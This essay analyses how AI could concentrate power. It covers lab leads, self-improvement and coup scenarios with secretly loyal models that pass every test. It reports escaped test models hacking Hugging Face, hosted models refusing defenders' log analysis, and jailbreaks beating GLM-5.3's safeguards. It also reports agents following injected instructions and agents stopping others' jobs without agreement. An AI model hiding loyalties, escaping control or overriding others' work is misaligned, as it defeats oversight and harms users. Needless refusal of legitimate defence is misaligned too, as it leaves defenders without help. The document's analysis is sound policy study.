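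A model that is six months behind can still be dangerous. Epoch gave that same open model, Z.ai's GLM 5.3, security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model used the fixes to identify the flaws and built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each.

The gap in hardware between countries is much wider. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Epoch estimated in November that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. But several competing companies share the American total, so the country's roughly sevenfold lead over China doesn't give any one of them a lead of that size.

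### The models that outsiders can't test

All these comparisons use models' release dates. Raschka points out that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI gave outsiders an unusual look at the work of an unreleased model by posting 722 of its mathematics manuscripts, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI*. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them. Mathematicians could read the results and pay for GPT-6 Astra, but they couldn't use the model that produced them.

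OpenAI published these papers, but it could have spent the same months quietly using the model to find software flaws or design a better successor.

Other evidence about private models is thin. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, measured by how long those tasks take a skilled person. In early 2026 the best public models managed tasks of about 12 hours, and METR judged that the companies' internal models could probably manage 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. But METR's range for the public models ran from 5 to 61 hours, so this comparison is weak evidence of the size of the gap.

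Anthropic later let METR look inside the company for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information was confidential and could help other developers move faster. That is a fair reason for secrecy, but it means that the people best placed to judge how far ahead Anthropic is can't show others much of their evidence.

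### What is a head start worth?

A lead of a given number of months matters more when the technology is improving quickly. One way to measure a lead is in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it.

Suppose two developers have the same chips, but one is *L* years behind in its methods. If efficiency grows *k*-fold a year, the leader gets *k*^*L* times as much out of each chip. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that efficiency was growing about sixfold a year. If AI made research much faster, growth could reach, for example, a hundredfold a year, though nobody has measured such a rate.

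| Length of the lead | Advantage at sixfold growth | Advantage at hundredfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.6 times | 3.2 times |
| 6 months | 2.4 times | 10 times |
| 1 year | 6 times | 100 times |
| 2 years | 36 times | 10,000 times |

At the sixfold rate, a rival could offset a three-month lead by using 60% more chips. A two-year lead, the longest Anthropic hopes the US and its allies could gain over China, would be very hard to offset that way.

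The calculation assumes that growth is steady and that the follower's methods are exactly as good as the leader's were *L* years ago. It also treats a lag on benchmarks as a lag in methods, which is doubtful because Kimi may be three months behind partly because Moonshot has fewer chips. In that case, Moonshot's methods are better than Kimi's score suggests.

The US has received about 7.2 times as much computing power as China. That lead equals about 13 months of software progress when software improves sixfold a year, but it would equal only five months if software improved a hundredfold a year. Chips would still matter for discovering new methods, but a country with fewer chips could catch up sooner by learning the latest methods.

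### Could 5% of the chips outweigh the rest?

People worry most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. In Meta's August essay, Zuckerberg imagines such a system working on its own efficiency and says it could theoretically "squeeze 100x or more intelligence out of each gigawatt". Even with a fraction of the world's computing power, the system might then have more effective compute than everyone else combined.

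His arithmetic is right. Suppose a developer has a share *s* of the world's AI computing power and gets *m* times as much out of each chip as everyone else does. Its effective compute is *ms*, everyone else's is 1 − *s*, and the developer's share of the total is *ms* / (*ms* + 1 − *s*).

A developer with 5% of the world's chips would have only about 8% of effective compute with the 1.6-fold efficiency advantage from a three-month lead. With a 19-fold advantage it would have half, because 19 × 5% equals the remaining 95%. With Zuckerberg's hundredfold advantage it would have 84%. At that level of efficiency, a developer would need only about 1% of the world's chips to match everyone else combined.

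To be 19 times as efficient as its rivals, a developer would need to be about 20 months ahead if efficiency grew sixfold a year, but less than eight months ahead if it grew a hundredfold. Eight months is longer than the gaps between today's leading public models, but not implausibly long.

These figures depend on everyone else being equally efficient and nobody copying the leader. They also treat the rest of the world as one opponent, but a developer with 40% of effective compute might dominate a dozen smaller rivals that didn't cooperate. On the other hand, effective compute isn't the same as power, because a hundred times as many AI biologists would still have to wait for cells to grow, and a weapon design is useless without a factory to build it.

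Zuckerberg thinks any lab that refuses to let its AI direct a lot of computing power towards improving itself will fall behind the labs that allow it. He hopes several labs will reach self-improvement at about the same time and build enough data centres to stay competitive while still devoting most of their capacity to people's own goals.

That division of capacity might not protect people. Suppose Meta gave a self-improving system 10% of its chips and left 90% for its users. If the system became a hundred times as efficient and the users' agents didn't, the system would have about 92% of Meta's effective compute. If Meta passed on every improvement immediately, the users would keep their 90%. Zuckerberg says that people must direct most of the *intelligence*, so he seems to see the problem. But he doesn't say how quickly the improvements would reach users, and Meta currently gives its best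 models to subscribers first.

### From a better model to political power

A company with most of the world's effective compute would still need a way to make people obey it. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe several in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought.

The report argues that ordinary coups are vulnerable because the plotters need a lot of help. Soldiers have to follow them, officials have to keep working, and either group can refuse. If AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, a few plotters might no longer need their consent. The report's main concern is the leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials, and it identifies three things that would make a coup easier.

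The first is exclusive access. The head of a company whose AI had begun to improve itself might have the equivalent of thousands of first-rate hackers, strategists and weapons designers before anyone else did. This could happen while the model was still used only inside the company, so no customer or regulator would be using anything comparable.

The second is loyalty to one leader. A president could order the army to replace some of its soldiers with machines that obeyed him personally, perhaps arguing that they would be quicker and more reliable. If he ordered them to fire on a crowd, they might obey where a human officer could refuse.

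An executive might also secretly train a model to be loyal to them. The model could behave normally in every test and act on that loyalty only once it was running the army's drones. If the company's AI systems were also training their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. Users caught Grok looking up Elon Musk's opinions because they could see its searches, but a model trained to conceal its loyalty would be much harder to catch.

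The plotters could then take power by using military machines, hacking someone else's, or building their own force. They might also take power gradually and without force, by using AI to weaken courts and elections.

Most of this is still some way off, because armies would have to depend on autonomous weapons and AI would have to be far more reliable than the models that failed Epoch's tests. A company's chief executive acting alone also seems less dangerous than a head of state with the company's help. The state already has soldiers, prisons and the authority to give orders, and it mainly lacks people who will carry out every order they are given. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February, but Hegseth's response shows how much pressure a government can put on a company that refuses.

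#### What would make a coup harder?

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train their models to refuse to help with a coup, including models used inside the company and by the government. They also want auditors to check models for hidden loyalties, and companies to record how staff use the strongest models and protect those models from senior employees as well as outside hackers.

Another proposal is to give several groups, including different parts of the government and independent overseers, access to the most powerful capabilities at about the same time, so that no group has exclusive access. Armies would also buy AI from more than one supplier, so that one compromised model couldn't control everything.

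Of these measures, keeping records of internal use seems the easiest to justify. It would cost a company very little compared with training a model, and it would cover a period that most release reviews miss. The audits are more difficult because nobody can reliably prove that a model has no hidden loyalty. A head of state could repeal the rules for military AI, so those rules would need support from the legislature and the courts.

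Sharing access with several parts of the government is safer than Zuckerberg's plan to give officials unfinished models, because he doesn't say which officials would get them. If only the president's own agencies got them, those agencies might gain the exclusive access that the coups report warns about.

### What could bring the leader back?

In the past, rivals have caught up mostly by copying, sometimes quickly, as DeepSeek's R1 showed. Zuckerberg writes in the Meta essay that companies copy and absorb new ideas "within months", though he also calls a two-month advantage incredibly valuable. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, helps rivals copy the leader unless it keeps its best model internal.

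Employees also take ideas with them when they leave. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, and California, where many of the labs are based, mostly doesn't enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. Departures would spread fewer ideas if AI systems did most of the research, because fewer people would understand the methods. Fewer people would also be able to object to a developer's decisions, as OpenAI's employees did when the board fired Altman.

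A rival could catch up sooner by stealing the leader's weights. But if the leader's methods kept getting six times as efficient every year, the stolen model would be well behind a year later unless the thief had also taken the methods. Theft would therefore do more to spread today's dangerous abilities than to end a fast-moving lead, and the thief wouldn't necessarily use those abilities more responsibly than the leader.

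The leader would still need chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity the world adds each quarter has been doubling every nine months, so a developer that stopped buying would soon have a much smaller share of the total. Others could limit its growth by refusing to sell it chips, electricity or data-centre space. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, says computing power remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Even a self-improving system would need computing power to test its ideas, and further improvements might be much harder once it had made the easy ones.

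Governments could step in, as the US did in June. That would probably stop a company from using a lead to defy the state, provided officials knew about the lead in time. Intervention would be much less reassuring if officials took control of the model and used it themselves.

#### Sabotage as a deterrent

A foreign government could resort to sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now runs AI at Meta, argue that any major power would sabotage a rival's project before letting it gain a monopoly on superintelligence. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

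The rival would begin by spying on the project. It could then use insiders or cyberattacks to spoil a training run, and if that failed, it could attack power stations or the data centres. Because every government would expect this, none would try for a monopoly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend building data centres away from cities and making clear what would provoke an attack, to make a crisis less likely to turn into a war.

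Governments would plausibly consider sabotage, because a country that expected a rival to become permanently dominant would have very little to lose by damaging some computers. But nuclear deterrence works partly because a missile launch is hard to miss, whereas a breakthrough that made the same chips 19 times as useful wouldn't show up on a satellite photograph. A government that attacked on a false alarm could start the conflict it was trying to avoid.

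The theory also applies much more to countries than to companies. China's threat might discourage the United States from trying to dominate the world, but it wouldn't stop an American president from using AI against Americans, or help Anthropic's customers if OpenAI got too far ahead.

### Has AI started to speed up its own development?

In November OpenAI released perplexity scores that make rapid self-improvement look more plausible. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between when it predicts the next piece of a text, so lower scores are better. Pachocki (2026) published the scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, even though competitors would learn from them where OpenAI stood, because he wants labs to use perplexity as a shared safety measure.

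METR's researchers fitted two straight lines to the results for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell about 2% a year before the change and 14% a year after it. Each further improvement usually takes more resources than the last, so one would expect a slowdown. METR left out an unreleased OpenAI model that scores better still.

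A sevenfold change in this measure doesn't mean AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast, because perplexity reflects only the first stage of training. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same perplexity but scored 127 and 149 on Epoch's index, and much of the difference came from later training, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. OpenAI also measured perplexity on a small amount of its own code. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph comes from how OpenAI measured perplexity, though Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

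The broader capability indexes don't show the same break. METR has suggested that the mismatch may arise because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) stresses that this is only a hypothesis.

Something other than self-improving AI could also explain OpenAI's fast progress. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), OpenAI had struggled for about two years to scale up the first stage of training. It may then have solved the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once and used computing power it already had. If so, the company was catching up to where it should have been, and the fast progress might not continue.

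Anthropic's progress has sped up too. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph of the company's models and found that the graph fits a jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. That speedup would be useful, but it is far too small to make efficiency grow a hundredfold a year.

OpenAI's progress on Epoch's index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason at length before answering. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that the second change might be the same method reaching Anthropic a year later, though many people attribute it to AI helping with research. If nostalgebraist is right, the method gave OpenAI a temporary lead, which ended when Anthropic caught up.

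This is the best historical evidence that a lead can disappear even after a major discovery. But it comes from a period when people did most of the research, which may be changing. Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of advances in training as early as 2027. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research needs, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure.

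Faster progress wouldn't give one developer control if all the leading labs sped up together. A three-month lead would matter more, but it wouldn't grow. The danger is that a better model could make its owner's research faster than everyone else's, so that three months becomes six and then twelve. Neither company's data shows that happening. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's perplexity curve in December, but says the measure misses much of what makes models capable.

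Kaplan also writes that better methods have contributed more than extra computing power to recent progress, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less computing power than outsiders had assumed. This makes it easier for a rival to catch up once it learns the methods, but also easier for a developer to hide a growing lead, because governments and competitors can count a company's data centres much more easily than they can find out what its researchers know.

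## Does giving everyone access make power more balanced?

Zuckerberg thinks the best protection against one lab's growing lead is to give everyone superintelligence, so that people and institutions can check one another. This could fail if attackers gain more from a model than defenders do, or if rich users get far more out of it than poor ones. Agents that each serve their own user well might also produce bad results as a group. And once AI does most of the work, people might have powerful agents but nothing to offer that others need.

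### Can defence keep pace with attack?

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been useful or mixed, but he worries about a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in ten million wanted to use it, a world of eight billion people would contain 800 such people, and everyone else could be unable to stop them even if they owned the same bomb.

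Bostrom thinks civilisation could survive a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, only with far better policing and global governance, which might mean watching everybody all the time. People who fear concentrated power therefore have a good reason to look for another remedy.

The usual alternative is to make society harder to hurt. *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), an essay from the Stimson Center, an American think tank, applies this idea to hacking by calling for faster patching and more investment in cyber defence. Resilience works well when people can survive the first attacks and learn from them, but it doesn't help much if the first attack could kill millions.

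Software suits this approach because a company can search its own code before releasing it, and one fix protects everyone who installs it. If both sides use the same model, the flaws that the company missed will probably be hard for the attacker to find too. Zuckerberg expects superintelligence to eventually make most of the world's code "verifiably secure", which is plausible. In the meantime, Glasswing's partners are finding flaws faster than people can repair them, and some hospitals will keep using old machines that nobody updates.

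Protecting people from disease is much harder than fixing software. In January 2020, Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine about two days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised it 11 months later, because the company had to test it on people and manufacture it. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only about two days. AI could also speed up trials, and governments could build factories in advance, but nobody can vaccinate a billion people overnight, the way a software company can send a fix to a billion phones.

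Zuckerberg points out in Meta's August essay that criminals have less financial reason to make a virus than to hack a bank. This makes an attack less likely, but it doesn't deter someone whose motive isn't money.

It could therefore make sense to give everyone help with cybersecurity while keeping help with dangerous biological viruses from nearly everyone. A developer can try to do this when the model runs on its own servers. If it publishes the weights of a model that is good at both, it can't remove the ability to help with biological viruses from the copies people have downloaded.

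### What have people done with open models?

An open model helped Hugging Face a lot in July 2026, after OpenAI's escaped test models broke into its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff had to make sense of more than 17,000 recorded events. They first sent the logs to leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Staff then ran Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 on their own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen passwords in the logs inside the company.

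*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models that refused as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Willison considers the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. Zuckerberg also cites it, but he describes companies using open models to patch flaws, whereas Hugging Face describes using one to investigate an attack that had already happened.

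The incident is good evidence that safeguards can hinder defenders and that an open model is a useful backup, but it doesn't show that everyone needs the same access. In October, three months after the attack, Anthropic began letting security teams apply to use Mythos for work such as responding to attacks. With that kind of access in July, Hugging Face might not have needed an open model. Hugging Face itself says the incident is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

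Two security firms also found that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws (Axios, *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). But it would help attackers too. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help build working attacks on software and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models. The model resisted jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models, but anyone who downloads it can remove the safeguards.

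In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 in a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards never stopped it from trying. The simulated network had no defenders and deliberately contained a way in, so the result is most relevant to small companies with poor security.

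In August, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards because the model was so good at hacking (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). The extra work doesn't seem to have helped much. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. None of those techniques worked against Claude with its safeguards on. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

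Anthropic sells a competing product, and the committee wants American companies to rely less on Chinese AI, but others have reached similar conclusions. Just Security notes that five CAISI reports since January 2025 have found significant security weaknesses in Chinese open models. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

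Tests like these measure what a model will do when asked, but not how many people ask or how many of them could have done the same damage without the model.

#### The attacks on South Korea's banks

The best evidence of real misuse comes from South Korea, where hackers broke into several large banks in late September and early October. Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, reports the findings of the security company CrowdStrike, which believes the attacker may have been a Chinese speaker who wanted money. The attacker used ARTEX, a Chinese tool that automates break-ins for security testing, with three AI models: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6.

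By mid-October, regulators had counted 16 companies affected by the cyberattacks and about 100,000 exposed personal records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said people could now use AI to hack easily without specialised skills (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). Demand deposits at the five largest banks fell about 3% in 11 days, from 675.5 to 655.4 trillion won (Park, 2026, *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks*).

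The attacks show that the danger is no longer hypothetical, but they are weaker evidence of the effect of publishing weights. The attacker may have rented all three models from hosting services instead of downloading them, and xAI normally keeps its newest models on its own servers. The banks also had ordinary security weaknesses. Regulators reviewed 555 financial firms and found security deficiencies at 130 of them.

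As Zuckerberg's theory predicts, banks have since hired specialists and started using AI to look for weaknesses in their own systems, but they started after the attackers did.

### The same model and a thousand times the computing power

Suppose a single run of a model has a chance *p* of finding a way into a computer system. Someone who can afford *n* independent runs will succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A person with one run would then have a chance of *p*, while a company with 1,000 runs of the same model would have a chance of 1 − (1 − *p*)^1000.

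| Chance that one run succeeds | Person with one run | Company with 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 1% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.001% | About 1% |

If a company can run a model 1,000 times and a user can run it once, the company is about twice as likely to succeed at a task the model completes half the time, but more than 600 times as likely at a task it completes once in 1,000 runs. Equal access to a model therefore equalises people most on routine work and least on difficult problems, where success might give someone power over others.

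Real runs aren't fully independent, because a model tends to make the same mistakes each time. The company also has to know which run succeeded. That is easy if the run opens a locked system or produces a proof that a computer can check. It is harder in court, because a lawyer can't try 1,000 arguments on the judge and keep the best one. Zuckerberg's superintelligent lawyer example therefore supports his theory better than his cybersecurity example does, though a landlord could still use the extra runs to search every similar case for something useful.

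Prices make this kind of difference likely. At the API price of GPT-6.2 Astra, the personal agent described earlier would cost about $360 a month, which most tenants of a large property company couldn't pay. The company could pay $360,000 a month for a thousand of them if a lot of money depended on the result.

An auction could widen the gap. Suppose Meta has 100 units of spare computing power to sell. Ninety-nine tenants each bid $20 for one unit, and a property company bids $30 for each of the 100. If the highest bids win and the winners pay the highest losing bid, the company gets all 100 units for $20 each. The company pays "the lowest price possible", as Zuckerberg promises, but the tenants get only the free version.

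Meta could limit how much any one customer buys, or set aside a large free allowance for everyone. If Meta released the model's weights, a company could easily avoid such a limit by downloading the model and running it on as many chips as it could rent.

Zuckerberg's safety argument also relies on unequal computing power. He writes that defenders "will also have more compute", and so will get more intelligence from the same models than attackers do. This is probably true of a large bank facing a lone criminal, but not of a village clinic facing a foreign intelligence agency. Somebody with more computing power would have to defend the clinic, which would then depend on them.

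### What happens when everyone's agents meet?

Zuckerberg thinks people and institutions with competing interests "naturally check and balance each other". Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested something close to this in *Worse Together*, with support from an Anthropic research programme. They put up to five recent models through 77 simulated scenarios in which several people wanted a share of the same thing, usually repeating each scenario 20 times. Either one agent served everyone, or each person had their own agent and the agents could usually message each other.

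The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5, with messages allowed.

| What people shared | How the researchers measured success | One agent each | One agent for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 30% | 64% |
| Machines for testing code before a deadline | Share of the best possible value | 81% | 92% |
| A full clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% |
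| A group order or booking | One person's special request honoured | About half as often | About twice as often |

Large groups did badly partly because many agents did nothing. With the computing budget, 66% of Claude Sonnet 5's agents took some action in groups of four, but only 10% did in groups of 16. With group orders, the special request was almost always sent to the agent that placed the order, but it arrived before the agent ordered in only 47% to 67% of cases.

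In the computing tests, GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other people's jobs without agreement about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher overall, so a good result for the group could still mean that one person's agent had overridden the others.

This casts doubt on the word "naturally", but it doesn't refute the balance-of-power argument. Paliskara and colleagues measured how well groups used a shared resource, not whether anybody could dominate the others. Their single agent was also trying to serve everyone. Zuckerberg objects to a central superintelligence because somebody would own it and put some people's values first, and these experiments had no such owner.

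Better rules also helped. Giving the clinic agents stricter instructions about booking urgent patients raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the single agent's. A check that stopped agents from ordering until they had read their messages fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed group orders, compared with 45.5% when the researchers reran them without the check.

Separate agents can do very well if somebody writes good rules for them and enforces those rules. A clinic can do that for its own calendar. When billions of agents meet on Meta's or OpenAI's platforms, the company will probably write the rules, which would give it power over everybody's agents even if each one were loyal to its user.

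Agents that run on the same model may also make the same choice at the same time. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested agents choosing a road after receiving a shared forecast of what others would do. The agents crowded onto one road, and the average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any one agent could have saved 69 minutes by switching. Groups of people split almost evenly between the roads. When 15 agents shared the roads with five people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44. This supports Zuckerberg's wish for several labs with different models, but also shows why a billion agents from Meta alone wouldn't be a billion independent checks.

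Someone else can also take control of a person's agent. When NIST, the American standards agency that runs CAISI, tested DeepSeek's R1-0528, agents based on the model were on average 12 times as likely as agents based on American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. Some sent phishing emails or gave away their users' passwords. Newer models may resist such instructions better, but someone whose agent can be turned against them is worse off than they would be without one.

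### Who needs people when AI does the work?

People might lose power even if their AI agents are perfectly loyal. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do most of what people do, these institutions will have less reason to serve them.

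This can happen without anyone planning it, because each step can seem sensible to whoever takes it. A company that keeps its human staff may lose business to one that uses cheaper AI. As companies replace staff with AI, governments collect less tax from wages and more from AI companies, so they give those companies more attention. The companies use their money and AI to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for people to reverse the process.

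Nurses, for example, have power in pay negotiations today because they can strike, and the hospital can't run without them. A superintelligent agent could help them find the hospital's weak points and argue their case better. But if machines did the nursing, the hospital could ignore the nurses however good their argument was.

Zuckerberg replies that computing power will always be limited, so it will make more sense to use it to invent new things than to automate existing jobs. He expects people to move into new work, as they did when most stopped farming. He is right that machines wouldn't take every job they could do. But if a company can buy an hour of accounting from an AI for 50 cents, it won't pay a person much more than that for the same work. Zuckerberg also wants to make computing power as cheap as possible, and wages are safer if it stays expensive.

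People could have power for reasons other than their work. Pensioners mostly don't work, yet politicians in many democracies are afraid to upset them because they vote. People who owned shares in AI companies would also have income and some influence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues would answer that laws protecting votes and property depend on who has power, so these protections might weaken.

Oil-rich countries suggest what could happen if AI makes governments less dependent on their citizens. Their governments need less tax from citizens, and many give citizens little say. Norway is an exception, probably because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. If the comparison holds, people would do best to secure political rights and a share of the income from AI while employers and governments still need them. Personal agents could help people campaign for these things, but giving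 everyone an agent wouldn't be enough to secure them.

### Does restricting access make things worse?

The Stimson Center accepts that temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos but thinks it is a bad general policy.

1. Restriction can't last, because other developers catch up within months.
2. While companies and officials concentrate on keeping attackers out, they neglect the weak systems that make attacks so damaging.
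3. A few companies and government agencies gain control over who can use AI and what answers people get.
4. Foreign governments see that the US can cut them off, so they turn to Chinese models.

Events have supported the first point. The essay, published on 29 June, predicted that an open model would have Mythos's risky abilities within a year. Three months later, Anthropic's researchers announced that such a model existed.

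The second point is weaker. The essay notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cyber defence agency's 2027 budget. The cut would be foolish, but there is little reason to think the administration would have preserved the funding if Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone. Restricting access can also be compatible with repairing flaws. Glasswing's partners fixed many because they had access that attackers lacked.

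Small organisations do get left out, however. Zuckerberg argues that society secures "the long tail of systems" by giving everyone cybersecurity skills, and he has a point, because Anthropic chose partners that huge numbers of people depend on. It would never have chosen a savings bank in Busan, yet savings banks were among the victims in October.

The worry about power is also well founded. On 2 June, President Trump ordered the creation of a clearinghouse to coordinate federal screening of some frontier models for up to 30 days before release. The same government had just tried to punish Anthropic for refusing its terms. An administration that can delay a model for safety reasons could also delay one to settle a dispute. If every strong model is hosted, officials only have to pressure a few companies.

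Universal access wouldn't remove the power of the government and the leading companies. They would still have far more computing power than everyone else, along with models that nobody outside had seen. Open weights are valuable because officials can't take them away, but they don't make people equal in power to those officials.

A restriction with a published end date would answer much of the objection. A developer could give defenders a new model first, accept applications from small organisations as well as large ones, and commit to a wider release after, for example, four months. UK AISI found that open models trail closed ones in hacking by only months, so a much longer restriction would often outlast the head start it gave defenders. Four months is enough time to repair a lot of software but not to develop and distribute a vaccine, so the developer would need a better reason than the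 end of a waiting period to open access to biological capabilities.

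## Would an agreed slowdown spread power or entrench the leaders?

A developer that holds back a finished model gives other people time to prepare for it, but the developer can still use that model to build the next one. In 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed slowing down the work on the next model too. Rivals would have a chance to catch up if only the leading labs slowed down, but if everyone slowed down equally, the leaders could stay in front for as long as the agreement lasted.

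### Why is it hard to slow down alone?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that America's leading AI developers increasingly thought they might soon need a slowdown, but that no lab could risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

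*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race like this, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI.

1. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ. It chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
2. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. They matter less when µ is large, because skill then decides most races.
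3. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
4. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are five teams, µ is 2, enmity is 1, and nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If they all take every precaution, each has a 20% chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by 0.1 raises its chance to about 25%, which adds 0.05 to its expected payoff. The cut also creates a 10% risk of disaster in the 20% of cases where the team would have won anyway, which subtracts 0.02. Every team therefore keeps cutting until safety falls to 0.4. Winning is then worth only 0.4, so another cut of 0.1 would add 0.02 and subtract 0.02. At that level of safety, the winner causes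 a disaster 60% of the time.

If there were only two teams, each would already win half the time. The first cut in safety would then lose a team 0.05 as well as gain it 0.05, so neither would have a reason to make it. In general, teams that know nothing about capabilities choose a safety level of *s* = µ/(*en*), or total safety if that comes to more than 1.

The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2.

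| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 45% |

Knowing more makes the race more dangerous here, because a leader that can see a rival close behind has to cut corners to stay ahead. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous too, except when µ is high and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

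These results are a problem for people who want to spread power by having more labs. In the model, each new lab counts as another team, and the fear of Google that helped to inspire OpenAI and xAI counts as enmity. More teams and more enmity both make a disaster more likely. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, which would leave fewer people in control of the most powerful AI.

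Reducing enmity between labs would make the race safer without removing any competitors. A lab would have less reason to race if it expected to share in a rival's success, or if it trusted the law to stop the winner from abusing its position. Limits on what a leader can do with its AI might therefore make the race safer as well as protecting everyone else.

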